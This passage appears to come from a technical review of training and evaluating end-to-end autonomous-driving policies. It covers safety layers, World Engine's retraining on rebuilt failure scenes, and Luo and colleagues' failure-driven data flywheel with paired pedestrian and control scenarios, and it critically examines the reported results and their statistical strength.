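Here $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost of action $a$ in state $s$. If the car needs to brake at 3.4 m/s² or more to stop a metre short of the pedestrian, the layer raises a proposed 1 m/s² to 3.4 m/s² but leaves a proposed 4 m/s² unchanged. In this version the prediction comes from a learned approximation, so the layer can make mistakes too.

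Control barrier functions replace the learned prediction with a condition on a safety margin $h$, such as the distance left before the car would come within a metre of the pedestrian's line. At each step, the margin may shrink only by a fixed share $\kappa$:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\kappa)\,h_t$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$ and ten steps per second, a car with a margin of 4 metres may move at most 0.4 metres in the next step, which limits it to 4 m/s. The margin never becomes negative as long as the condition holds, but the car may not be able to meet the condition. For example, at 8 m/s with a margin of 8 metres, it would have to start braking at about 8 m/s², which some cars can't do on a wet road.

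If the layer is also active during training, the program has to record the action the vehicle actually took. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy otherwise learns from false examples. In the case above, the log would show that braking at 1 m/s² kept the pedestrian safe, when the layer had braked at 3.4 m/s². Even with correct records, the policy may come to rely on the layer, so a developer who tests the two together should count the layer's interventions as well as crashes.

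The layer can respond only to what the vehicle has detected. While the pedestrian is still behind the van, a rule about her distance doesn't restrict the car's speed. Unless the layer also has a rule for places where people might be hidden, the policy itself has to slow the car before she appears.

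## Retraining on failures found in driving logs

A policy can only learn to slow down before a hazard appears if it has realistic streets to practise on, and companies with fleets have recorded many. In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions found recorded scenes that a camera-based policy failed, rebuilt them as interactive simulations, varied the traffic and retrained the policy. They did this first on public data and then with Huawei's production system, which they also tested on the road.

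### Finding and rebuilding the scenes

The policy in the public experiment has 58.3 million parameters. It takes in four recent frames from each of eight cameras and picks one path from a fixed list. It learned by imitating human drivers in about 52,000 scenes, half of NAVSIM's training set. Li and colleagues then ran it on the same scenes in a simple simulator, which moved the ego vehicle along each planned path while other road users repeated their recorded movements. The simulator flagged 5,340 scenes, about one in ten, where the vehicle hit something or left the road. The policy had already imitated the human drivers in all of them, so training it to imitate the same recordings again was unlikely to help much.

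The simulator needs only boxes and a map to find a collision, but a camera-based policy needs images to practise on, including images from places where the recording vehicle never was. 3D Gaussian splatting supplies them. It represents a street as a huge number of blurry, semi-transparent ellipsoids, called Gaussians, each with a position, orientation, size, opacity and colour. A program renders the street from the recorded camera positions, compares the result with the real images and laser distances, and adjusts the ellipsoids until the two match. To colour a pixel $p$, it goes through the ellipsoids along the line of sight from front to back:

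$$c_p = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of ellipsoid $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the front ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.8 and the next one 0.5, they supply 80% and 10% of the colour, and whatever lies behind them supplies the rest. The calculation works for any camera position. The program also stores each vehicle and pedestrian separately from the background, so it can move or remove them.

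The images are good near the recorded path but get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from it. A policy learning to swerve around an obstacle may therefore train on flawed images.

Fitting every scene separately also takes time. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs a scene in one pass. Across 140 scenes, with six 20-second runs per scene, five policy configurations ranked in the same order as they did in individually fitted reconstructions. That supports using the faster method to compare policies, although both kinds of reconstruction could produce the same ranking and still differ from real driving.

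### Varying the traffic

A second model, which Li and colleagues call the behaviour world model, generates the traffic. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into paths for all the surrounding vehicles at once. If the developer sets where a vehicle should end up, the model generates a plausible path to that point.

Li and colleagues used this to create two kinds of variant. For mild variants, they shifted the destinations of the vehicles near the conflict by up to a metre. For hostile ones, they picked a vehicle close to the ego vehicle, typically one of the nearest three, and sent it to within a metre or two of the ego vehicle's own destination, which often makes it cut in. A program then adjusted the paths so that a real vehicle could follow them, and discarded variants that began with an unavoidable collision or took a vehicle off the road.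 The flagged scenes yielded 31,508 frames for training.

These checks cover the starting arrangement and the road boundaries. A car could still cut in so late that nobody could brake in time, and the paper doesn't describe a test for this like the one Ruan and colleagues used, so some of the practice problems may have no solution.

### Reward and the KL penalty

Training on thousands of near-collisions could spoil the policy's ordinary driving. To prevent this, Li and colleagues maximise the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original policy:

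$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\left[R(\tau) - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the discounted reward of a run, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy, and $p$ is a mixture of recorded and simulated driving. The weight $\lambda$ is a constant, unlike the multiplier in constrained training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

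$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}$$

The divergence is zero if the new policy chooses each action as often as the original does. Suppose the original policy brakes 10% of the time when a pedestrian steps out and otherwise keeps going. A new policy that brakes 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that brakes 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.76.

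A large penalty weight $\lambda$ can preserve the failure that the training should remove, while a small one may let ordinary driving deteriorate. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes the objective chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$, where $r(a)$ is the action's reward. If braking earns 1 point and hitting the pedestrian earns 0, this policy brakes practically every time when $\lambda = 0.1$, but only 45% of the time when $\lambda = 0.5$.

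The released code also restrains the policy in other ways. According to the project's *AlgEngine Configuration Guide*, retraining leaves the image-processing networks unchanged, adjusts the planner through small added components, and still includes some imitation. The guide lists no separate KL term among the loss weights, so these measures may provide much of the restraint in practice. It also notes that the default weights are not fully stable and need tuning.

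The reward uses the same formula as the PDM score, but with a slightly stricter time-to-collision limit of 1.0 second instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues gave progress and time to collision equal weight because this helped avoid policies that stop indefinitely or rush through near misses. NVIDIA suggests a simpler first reward for AlpaGym, its tool for closed-loop training. This reward is progress minus fixed penalties of 10 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road, so enough progress can outweigh the penalties.

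### Which training data helped

Li and colleagues ran the closed-loop tests on 288 of the 12,146 scenes in NAVSIM's test set, choosing ones that baseline models were likely to fail. The policy drove each rebuilt scene for four seconds among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. It succeeded if it avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Retraining raised the success rate from 73.66% to 88.89%, cutting failures from about 76 to 32.

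They also retrained the same original policy on other kinds of data. In the table, the first two result columns give the PDM score for single plans, and the last three come from the closed-loop tests. Progress is relative to the distance the human driver covered.

| Training after imitation | Ordinary scenes, PDM score | Failure-prone scenes, PDM score | Success (%) | Progress | Closed-loop PDM score |
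|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66 | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| More imitation, failure logs | 87.50 | 52.55 | 74.51 | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary logs | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63 | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Reinforcement learning, failure logs | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35 | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, rebuilt failures with replayed traffic | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20 | 32.49 | 63.22 |
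| Reinforcement learning, simulated runs without the traffic model | 88.53 | 61.88 | 77.96 | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full method | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89 | 47.66 | 70.12 |

Training the policy further to imitate the human drivers in the scenes it had failed raised its success rate by less than one percentage point. Reinforcement learning on ordinary logs made the policy drive farther and fail more often, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

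Retraining on the failure logs raised the score for single plans in failure-prone scenes by 12 points but didn't improve the closed-loop success rate. This is probably because recordings only show the street from the human driver's path, so the policy gets no practice continuing from where its own driving has led.

Replayed traffic in rebuilt scenes gave a success rate of 87.20%, almost as high as the full method's, but progress dropped by 30% and the score on ordinary scenes fell by three points. The policy apparently avoided many collisions by driving more slowly. Simulated runs without the traffic model gave the most progress but a success rate of only 77.96%. Adding the traffic model raised success by 11 percentage points and lowered progress by 9 points. The full method produced a policy much safer than the original and about as fast.

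Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over replays to traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, but the settings in the configuration guide make this hard to confirm. The replay run leaves out the real failure recordings and filters the simulated data differently. The other two runs take their simulated data from folders labelled "NR", the paper's abbreviation for non-reactive. The run without the traffic model also uses simulated collision scenes only, whereas the full method adds scenes in which the vehicle left the road or hardly moved. If the published runs used these settings, readers can't use the table to separate the effect of the traffic from that of the chosen scenes.

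The results also seem to vary between training runs. OpenDriveLab's *WorldEngine*, the project's GitHub page, has a version of the table marked "early stage". In that version, the replay policy succeeds in only 76.39% of scenes and the policy trained without the traffic model in 85.07%, so the traffic model contributes 4 points instead of 11. Only the row for the full method is the same in both versions. In both, every kind of simulated practice leads to more successes than training on the recorded failures does, and the full method does best. The order of the other two kinds of simulated practice and the size of the gaps are much less certain.

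The evaluation favours the retrained policy partly because the PDM score is nearly identical to the training reward. Even the success rate depends on two of the reward's conditions, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

The other problem is that the tests were chosen by failure. If two policies each fail a different 5% of all scenes, the second will look far better on the scenes that the first fails, although neither is the better driver. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the policy retrained on ordinary logs did worse on the 288 scenes than the original. But the closed-loop tests included no other scenes, so they couldn't reveal new failures elsewhere. The experiment's only evidence about ordinary driving is the score for single plans.

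### Ten or fourteen times as much data

Li and colleagues also compared retraining with collecting more data. They trained policies by imitation on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes. Adding scenes steadily improved ordinary driving, but the gains shrank in failure-prone scenes. The retrained policy, which had started from about 52,000 scenes, beat the one trained on all 103,000.

Matching this gain in closed loop through imitation alone would take an estimated 10 times as much data according to the paper's main text, or about 14 times according to a figure caption and the project's web page. Starting from 52,000 scenes, that would be roughly 520,000 or 720,000, five to seven times the largest training set in the experiment. Both estimates extrapolate a curve that was already flattening, so a small change in the fit would change them a lot. The comparison with twice the data was measured rather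 than extrapolated, and is a good result in its own right.

Retraining doesn't remove the need for the recordings, either. In *World Modeling for Physical AI*, Chitta (2026), who co-authored World Engine, calls imitation the main way to improve the policy. In this view, such a system still depends on collecting and curating enormous amounts of driving data.

### Tests on Huawei's production system

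The second experiment used Huawei's driver-assistance system, which runs on more than a million vehicles. Its policy had learned from about 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities. For retraining, Li and colleagues mixed one million generated clips with five million clips of common driving. They then tested the policy on the vehicle's own computer, feeding it simulated sensor data for about 20 seconds per scenario.

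| Test scenarios | Number | Event | Reduction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | collisions at intersections | 24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | cut-in collisions | 45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | low time to collision | 13.4% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | collisions with moving objects | 13.2% |
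| Common driving | 10,986 | collisions with stationary objects | 20.0% |

All six measures improved, including those for common driving. This is better evidence than the nuPlan experiment that the policy did not lose skills. The project's web page presents the 45.5% as the reduction in simulated collisions, but it applies only to cut-ins and is by far the largest of the six improvements. The traffic model's hostile variants are also mostly cut-ins, so one would expect the method to help most there.

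The paper gives no collision counts. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 and a fall from 220 to 120 are both reductions of 45.5%, but the first could easily be chance. The paper also doesn't report progress for these tests, so a slower policy could account for part of the improvement. It doesn't include a comparison with a policy that received the same amount of extra training on common driving alone. The retraining took 15,000 processor-hours, on top of 40,000 for the original policy.

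On the road, the retrained policy drove about 200 km in Shanghai without an intervention. It drove a 65 km route of mainly urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70 km route through town streets once at night. The original policy needed one intervention, when it tried to accelerate after a car in the next lane had begun to merge, forcing the other driver to abandon the lane change.

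One intervention against none says very little about which policy is safer. Suppose a policy needs an intervention every 200 km on average. If interventions occur independently, the chance of driving 200 km without one is

$$e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

A policy no better than the original could easily have driven 200 km without an intervention. If the two policies were equally good and one intervention occurred in total, the original policy would have it half the time. At 95% confidence, 200 km without an intervention only rules out rates above one per 67 km. Ruling out a rate of one per 200 km would take about 600 km without an intervention.

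The retrained policy handled a similar cut-in smoothly, but with a different driver and probably different gaps and speeds. The road test shows that the policy can control a real car in city traffic after so much training on rendered images. But the test can't confirm the reductions measured in simulation, where both policies can be run on the same scenarios.

### Other training in reconstructed streets

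*RAD* (2025) used reinforcement learning in scenes built with Gaussian splatting before World Engine did. During reinforcement learning, it continued to train on human driving, which serves much the same purpose as the KL penalty. In rebuilt scenes not used in training, its policy's collision rate was a third that of policies trained by imitation.

In *ReconDreamer-RL*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained the policy from *RAD* and tried to improve the rendered images away from the recorded path. They rendered views from a new path, used a video-generating model to repair the flaws, and refitted the reconstruction to the repaired images. They also made neighbouring cars cut in or brake suddenly. Because most recorded driving is straight ahead, they added ego paths with lane changes and sharp turns.

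The collision ratio fell from 0.238 for *RAD* to 0.077 for the full method. Removing the hostile cars raised it to 0.143, removing the repaired images raised it to 0.122, and removing the extra paths raised it to 0.117. All three additions seem useful, and better images matter nearly as much as harder traffic. In cut-in scenes, the ratio fell from 0.317 to 0.089. But some of the test scenes were edited to contain such events, so the policy had trained on something close to the test.

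The reported reduction in collisions also depends heavily on the tests and on the policy used for comparison. *RAD* showed a threefold difference in its own tests, but in the comparison by Ni and colleagues it had only 18% fewer collisions than the best imitation policy. Their own fivefold reduction is relative to the weakest of three imitation policies, and the reduction relative to the best is just under fourfold.

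### Hazards missing from the logs

Mining logs for failures can miss hazards that were absent from the recording, and better images won't fix this. If a recording shows a street with a parked van and nobody behind it, the policy can drive past at full speed without hitting anything, so the simulator doesn't flag the scene. The traffic model won't add a pedestrian, because it varies only flagged scenes, and only by changing the paths of road users already there. Luo and colleagues therefore had to insert their pedestrians.

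Li and colleagues acknowledge the method can't discover a type of hazard that no vehicle has recorded. They suggest adding scenarios from a generator or an adversarial search. They also say their traffic model is less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. That may be one reason collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by only 15.8% in the Huawei tests, although the paper doesn't examine the cause.

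### More than one round

Li and colleagues also tried running the retrained small policy on the logs, collecting the remaining failures and training again, but several rounds of this tended to make the policy unstable. They suspect that 58.3 million parameters are too few to learn new corrections without disturbing what the policy had already learned, but they give no measurements and don't know whether a larger model would remain stable. Their main results all come from a single round of retraining.

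This is common. According to Yang and colleagues, developers still mostly use such feedback as a fixed dataset for one stage of post-training. The explanation about size can at least be tested, since AlpaGym supports a driving model with 10 billion parameters, about 170 times as many as the policy that became unstable. A developer could also retrain the original policy once on the old and new failures together, rather than adding one correction on top of another, but Li and colleagues don't report trying that.

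## A full training loop with paired control scenarios

Several rounds of retraining made World Engine's small policy unstable, and World Engine's traffic model could not add a pedestrian to a street where none had been recorded. Luo and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into such streets and retrained their policies for five rounds, while keeping the error on ordinary driving within a set limit. In their method, which they call a failure-driven data flywheel, they measured which versions of the scenario the policy still failed after each round and generated more of those for the next. They also paired every scenario with a control, a copy of the street without the pedestrian, to discourage the policy from stopping beside every parked vehicle.

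### Building a scenario and its control

The scenarios take place in 140 street scenes from nuScenes, rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. A template places a parked vehicle near the kerb and a pedestrian behind its far end. A program then calculates when she must set off to produce the desired time to collision (TTC). For example, if the ego vehicle approaches at 4 m/s and the desired TTC is 1.5 seconds, its front bumper must be 6 metres from her path when she comes into view. If she walks 2 metres at 2 m/s before she is visible to the cameras, she must set off one second before that.

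The difficulty of a scenario is the braking it demands. With the reaction time and margin of the first van example, a car at 4 m/s has $4d-3$ metres in which to stop, where $d$ is the TTC in seconds. It must therefore brake at

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{4^2}{2(4d-3)} = \frac{8}{4d-3}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

At 1.1 seconds, the shortest time in the experiment, this is 5.7 m/s². A car that has slowed to 4 m/s can therefore stop in every scenario.

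The control has the same street, parked vehicle and approach but no pedestrian, so the camera images in the two scenarios are identical until the pedestrian appears, and no policy can tell them apart before then. The reference driver, a set of programmed rules, slows to 4 m/s before the parked vehicle in both. When the pedestrian appears, it brakes, waits until she is well clear of its path and drives on. In the control, it continues at 4 m/s and then speeds up. The control therefore discourages stopping when there is no pedestrian, but not slowing down in advance.

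A renderer produces the camera images along each of these drives. The policy trains by imitation learning, with no reward, to output the reference driver's next few seconds of driving from each image.

### Choosing what to practise next

Luo and colleagues used 100 of the scenes for training, 20 for development and 20 for a sealed test set. The development and sealed sets each contain 200 scenarios with their controls, 50 at each of four difficulty levels. The levels cover TTCs from 1.1 to 2 seconds, with boundaries at 1.15, 1.35 and 1.6 seconds.

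The first round adds 500 scenarios, with nearly equal numbers at each level. Afterwards, the retained policy plans from fixed moments in the development scenarios. A scenario counts as failed if any plan from the critical phase, which begins half a second before the pedestrian appears, would hit her. The failure rates $m_r(b)$ at the four levels $b$ after round $r$ form the failure map, which sets each level's share of the next 400 scenarios:

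$$q_{r+1}(b) = \frac{\max\{m_r(b),\,0.05\}}{\sum_{b'} \max\{m_r(b'),\,0.05\}}$$

If the policy fails 60%, 30%, 5% and 0% of the scenarios at the four levels, the next round contains 240, 120, 20 and 20 scenarios from those levels. The minimum of 0.05 keeps some practice at levels the policy has mastered. But the map distinguishes scenarios only by TTC. If a policy failed mainly when the pedestrian was a child, or came from the left, the quotas wouldn't reflect that.

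The new scenarios make up a fifth of the training samples, and the rest are ordinary nuScenes driving. When ReCogDrive was trained on the new scenarios alone, it avoided more collisions, but its error on recorded driving rose by 41.3%. The error rose by 4.3% when half the samples were ordinary driving and by 5.4% when four fifths were, so the larger share of ordinary driving doesn't seem necessary.

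Training saves a version of the policy after each pass through the data. A version is eligible if it meets these main conditions:

- It brakes unnecessarily in at most 10% of the checks in the control scenarios.
- It remains stopped for the pedestrian in at least 70% of the checks where it should.
- Its error on ordinary recorded driving is at most 10% above the original model's.

The eligible version with the fewest colliding plans on the development set becomes the candidate, and it replaces the current policy only if it does better on that set. In one comparison, accepting a fourth-round candidate without this requirement lowered the collision-free rate on the sealed set from 0.751 to 0.701.

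The sealed set isn't used for the quotas or for ranking versions. ReCogDrive's fourth round shows why a separate set is useful. The new version's development score must have risen for it to be accepted, but its sealed score fell from 0.751 to 0.746. The separation isn't quite complete, because the limit on ordinary driving error is checked on all of nuScenes' validation recordings, including those behind the sealed scenes. This probably made little difference, since the recordings contain no inserted pedestrians and are used only to check that limit.

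### Results for single plans

The experiment covers three models. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) turns a language model with three billion parameters into a planner that takes images from three cameras and builds its path from a list of 2,048 short movements. *ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as its planner, as World Engine does for traffic. In the original projects, both models were trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive's reinforcement learning used the PDM score as the reward and raised that score from 86.8 to 89.6. The third model, LAW, has no language model and plans from camera images and a navigation command, without being given its own speed.

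The table shows results on the sealed test set. The collision-free rate is the share of the 1,089 critical-phase plans that don't hit the pedestrian, not the share of scenarios passed. Progress is the length of the plan in the control scenario relative to the reference driver's.

| Model | Version | Collision-free rate | Slows before parked vehicle | Brakes when pedestrian appears | Brakes unnecessarily in control | Progress in control |
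|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | original | 0.261 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.751 |
| AutoVLA | after 5 rounds | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 0.914 |
| ReCogDrive | original | 0.390 | 0.297 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.884 |
| ReCogDrive | after 5 rounds | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.185 | 0.001 | 0.733 |
| LAW | original | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| LAW | after 5 rounds | 0.791 | 0.872 | 0.550 | 0.006 | 0.872 |

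The original LAW model had by far the best collision-free rate because it hardly moved. Its plans in the control scenarios covered 11% of the reference distance. After retraining, its collision-free rate fell to 0.791 but it drove much better, although it still planned to drive on in only 22% of cases after the pedestrian had gone.

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive roughly doubled their collision-free rates, and the gains are far larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test scenes. Luo and colleagues attribute them mainly to slowing down before the parked vehicle, since braking in response to the pedestrian barely improved. But earlier slowing could contribute only indirectly, because each critical-phase plan starts from the reference driver's position and speed, when the car has already slowed to 4 m/s. ReCogDrive probably learned to plan short, slow paths beside parked vehicles, which is consistent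 with its reduced progress in the control scenarios. AutoVLA's control plans became longer, so its gain may instead come from later moments, when the reference driver is already braking and the policy only has to keep braking.

The braking measure covers only the first image of the pedestrian, not those later moments. It checks whether the plan at that point is a metre shorter than in the control. The test is strict because she may be barely visible in that image, but a plan can pass and still lead the car to hit her. For this reason, *ExceptionDrive* (2026), another benchmark that compares plans with and without an inserted hazard, measures the change in a plan separately from the plan's safety.

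Poor rendering probably doesn't fully explain the weak response. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from real photographs and compared six models' plans with and without them. Where a reaction was needed, seeing the pedestrian improved the safety of the original AutoVLA's plans by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a score of 0.57 for human drivers' paths.

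A policy can also detect a hazard without acting on it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that also generates written reasoning. A simple classifier could detect an obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal visual data, yet 58.1% of the model's plans ran into the obstacle. Removing the model's record of its own past motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Steering the planning process with the obstacle's exact position, without retraining, cut collisions to 14.5% of plans.

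If AutoVLA and ReCogDrive also rely on their recent speed, they would tend to keep going when someone steps out. The results for LAW, the only one of the three without information about its own speed, fit this idea. Its braking response rose to 0.550, three times ReCogDrive's. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has retrained AutoVLA or ReCogDrive without the speed information to test this.

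### Training without the controls

To test whether the controls helped, Luo and colleagues removed them from ReCogDrive's training data, kept everything else the same, and compared the result with the third-round version of the full method.

| Training data | Collision-free rate | Brakes when pedestrian appears | Brakes unnecessarily in control | Progress in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With controls | 0.751 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.669 |
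| Without controls | 0.944 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.224 |

Training without controls taught the policy to stop beside parked vehicles whether or not anybody was there. The result looks much better judged by collisions alone, but the policy's plans for an empty street covered less than a quarter of the reference distance, and the appearance of a pedestrian changed its plans even less than before. This is as one would expect, since a pedestrian nearly always appeared after a parked vehicle of this kind in the training data.

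The policy trained without control scenarios still met the limit on unnecessary braking. That measure covers only the first half second of each plan, so a plan that starts at normal speed and then stops can pass. The problem is visible in the progress measure, but the selection rules for these rounds set no minimum for progress and would have allowed this policy. In this case, including control scenarios in the training data prevented the bad policy. A minimum for progress would be easy to add to the selection rules.

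Faulty scenarios cause a milder version of the same effect. The full method discards a scenario if, for example, a standard detector can't recognise the pedestrian when she appears. Without such checks, the collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.804, but the braking response fell to 0.095 and progress to 0.615. If the policy has to imitate braking for somebody it can't see, the parked vehicle is the only visible reason to brake.

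### Updated, frozen and equal quotas

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the failure map helps. After a shared first round, they trained ReCogDrive with quotas from a map updated every round, quotas from a map frozen after the first round, equal quotas, or random sampling. After 100,000 training steps in total, the collision-free rates were 0.751 for the updated map, 0.723 for the frozen one, and 0.691 for both equal quotas and random sampling.

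Dividing the training into rounds made little difference by itself. With equal quotas, training on all the data in a single stage gave 0.695, practically the same as training in rounds.

Concentrating on failures probably helps, but the evidence that updating the map helps is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the updated version runs from 0.715 to 0.787, which includes the frozen version's score. The two were about level after 80,000 steps, at 0.721 and 0.723, so the lead emerged only in the last stretch of training. The interval also reflects only the choice of test scenes. The paper reports no repeats of the training with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the scores vary between runs. The published 10.1% reduction in collisions comes from comparing these two versions.

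### From single plans to closed-loop driving

In the closed-loop tests, the policy drives through 163 of the sealed scenarios and their controls. It makes a new plan every half second, and the simulator carries out only the first half second of each plan. To pass safely, the car must get past the pedestrian's path without hitting anything or straying from the route. The table shows the original models, the versions trained on single plans, and those versions after two more rounds of closed-loop training.

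| Model | Version | Hits pedestrian (%) | Safe passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | original | 35.6 | 59.5 |
| AutoVLA | after open-loop rounds | 74.9 | 22.7 |
| AutoVLA | after closed-loop rounds | 12.3 | 78.5 |
| ReCogDrive | original | 43.6 | 15.3 |
| ReCogDrive | after open-loop rounds | 9.8 | 42.9 |
| ReCogDrive | after closed-loop rounds | 4.9 | 85.9 |
| LAW | original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LAW | after open-loop rounds | 0.0 | 22.7 |
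| LAW | after closed-loop rounds | 1.8 | 42.3 |

The open-loop rounds had more than doubled both AutoVLA's collision-free rate for single plans and its collisions when it drove. A developer who tested only single plans would have chosen a policy that hit the pedestrian three times out of four.

The paper doesn't identify the cause, but the training data suggest one. In the open-loop rounds, every image of the scenarios came from the reference driver's path, so the policy's small errors could compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps of its own driving. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that worst case is 4 errors per drive, compared with an average of 0.2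 for a policy that also errs only 1% of the time in its own situations.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data where the policy itself goes:

1. Let the current policy drive.
2. Ask the expert what it would do in each situation the policy reached.
3. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

In the closed-loop rounds, the policy drives through the training scenarios, and the reference driver makes a new plan from each state near the parked vehicle. The policy then learns to imitate these plans, mixed with four times as many samples of ordinary driving. As in the open-loop rounds, there is no reward, so none of the flywheel's results come from reinforcement learning. This procedure needs an expert that can plan from any state, which a rule-based driver can do with little compute but a recording of a human can't.

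This training reversed AutoVLA's decline and doubled ReCogDrive's safe passages. LAW improved less. It rarely hit the pedestrian, but in 56% of the scenarios it neither hit her nor passed safely. It made 96% of the reference progress in the controls, so it probably no longer stalled beside parked vehicles but often failed to start again after a pedestrian had crossed. The rule for choosing a closed-loop version does little to prevent this, because it is based only on collisions with the pedestrian and limits on progress in the controls and on ordinary driving error.

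### Adding a second skill

Luo and colleagues then trained AutoVLA and ReCogDrive for four rounds to stop at stop signs and give way to cross traffic. In the control scenarios for this task, the sign applies to the other road and the ego vehicle should drive on. They started once from the original models and once from the versions that had completed the open-loop pedestrian rounds. In the latter case, half of the generated data still came from the pedestrian task.

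| Model | Starting version | Stops before the line, before training | Stops before the line, after training | Pedestrian collision-free rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | original | 0.100 | 0.897 | not reported |
| AutoVLA | pedestrian-trained | 0.215 | 0.599 | 0.579 → 0.569 |
| ReCogDrive | original | 0.000 | 0.667 | not reported |
| ReCogDrive | pedestrian-trained | 0.003 | 0.358 | 0.765 → 0.733 |

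Both models kept most of what they had learned about pedestrians, and the drops are small enough to be due to chance. But they learned the new task much less well than the original versions did. Longer training might close this gap, at least for AutoVLA, whose score was still rising in the fourth round.

These figures rest on little evidence. The sealed test set has only two intersections where the ego vehicle must stop, with ten independent approaches between them. The score also comes from plans made 1.5 seconds before the reference driver stops, when the car is normally already braking. A policy could therefore do well on this test and still fail to start braking for the sign on its own. Stop signs were not tested in closed loop, and the pedestrian scenarios were not tested that way after the second course of training.

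### Trials on a test track

Finally, Luo and colleagues tested three versions of ReCogDrive on a Ford E-Transit van in an empty car park, without further training on real images. A rope pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle. The policy controlled the van's speed, and a trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver didn't have to brake to prevent a collision. Each version drove five trials with the dummy and five controls without it. The speeds and times in the table are medians.

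| Version | Safe passages | Speed when dummy appears (m/s) | Time to its path (s) | Later slowing (m/s) | Lowest speed in control (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 3.98 | 1.9 | 0.96 | 3.62 |
| After open-loop rounds | 4 of 5 | 2.87 | 3.6 | 1.71 | 3.91 |
| After closed-loop rounds | 2 of 5 | 4.36 | 1.9 | 0.77 | 3.38 |

Five trials leave a great deal of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for small numbers of robot trials, gives a plausible range for the true success rate. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, its limits at 95% confidence are

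$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

One success in five trials is compatible with a true success rate between 4% and 62%, two with 12% to 77%, and four with 38% to 96%. If the original and open-loop versions were equally good and five of their ten trials succeeded, the open-loop version would get at least four of the five successes about 10% of the time. Four successes against two is even weaker evidence of a real difference. Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

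Measurements such as speed can show a difference sooner than counts of successes, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found for robot policies. The open-loop version was more than 1 m/s slower when the dummy appeared and slowed more afterwards, although no version stopped completely. In the controls it was no slower than the original, so it wasn't simply driving slowly past the parked vehicle.

However, the trials may not have been equally hard. Multiplying the median speeds by the median times puts the van about 10 metres from the dummy's path in the open-loop version's trials and 7.6 metres in the original's. At 7.6 metres, the open-loop version's lower speed would have left about 2.6 seconds rather than 3.6. Multiplying medians gives only rough distances, but the dummy seems to have come out when the van was farther away in the open-loop version's trials, which would account for part of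 the improvement.

The closed-loop version had the best results in simulation but made only two safe passages. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training improved the first half second of each plan but made the rest worse, because the simulator never used the rest. When they scored whole plans in simulation, this version had a collision-free rate of 0.534, compared with 0.765 for the open-loop version. The delay on the van could make this worse, because computing a plan took about 0.8 seconds and the first half second had passed before the plan was ready. Simulating that delay during training would be one way to test this explanation.

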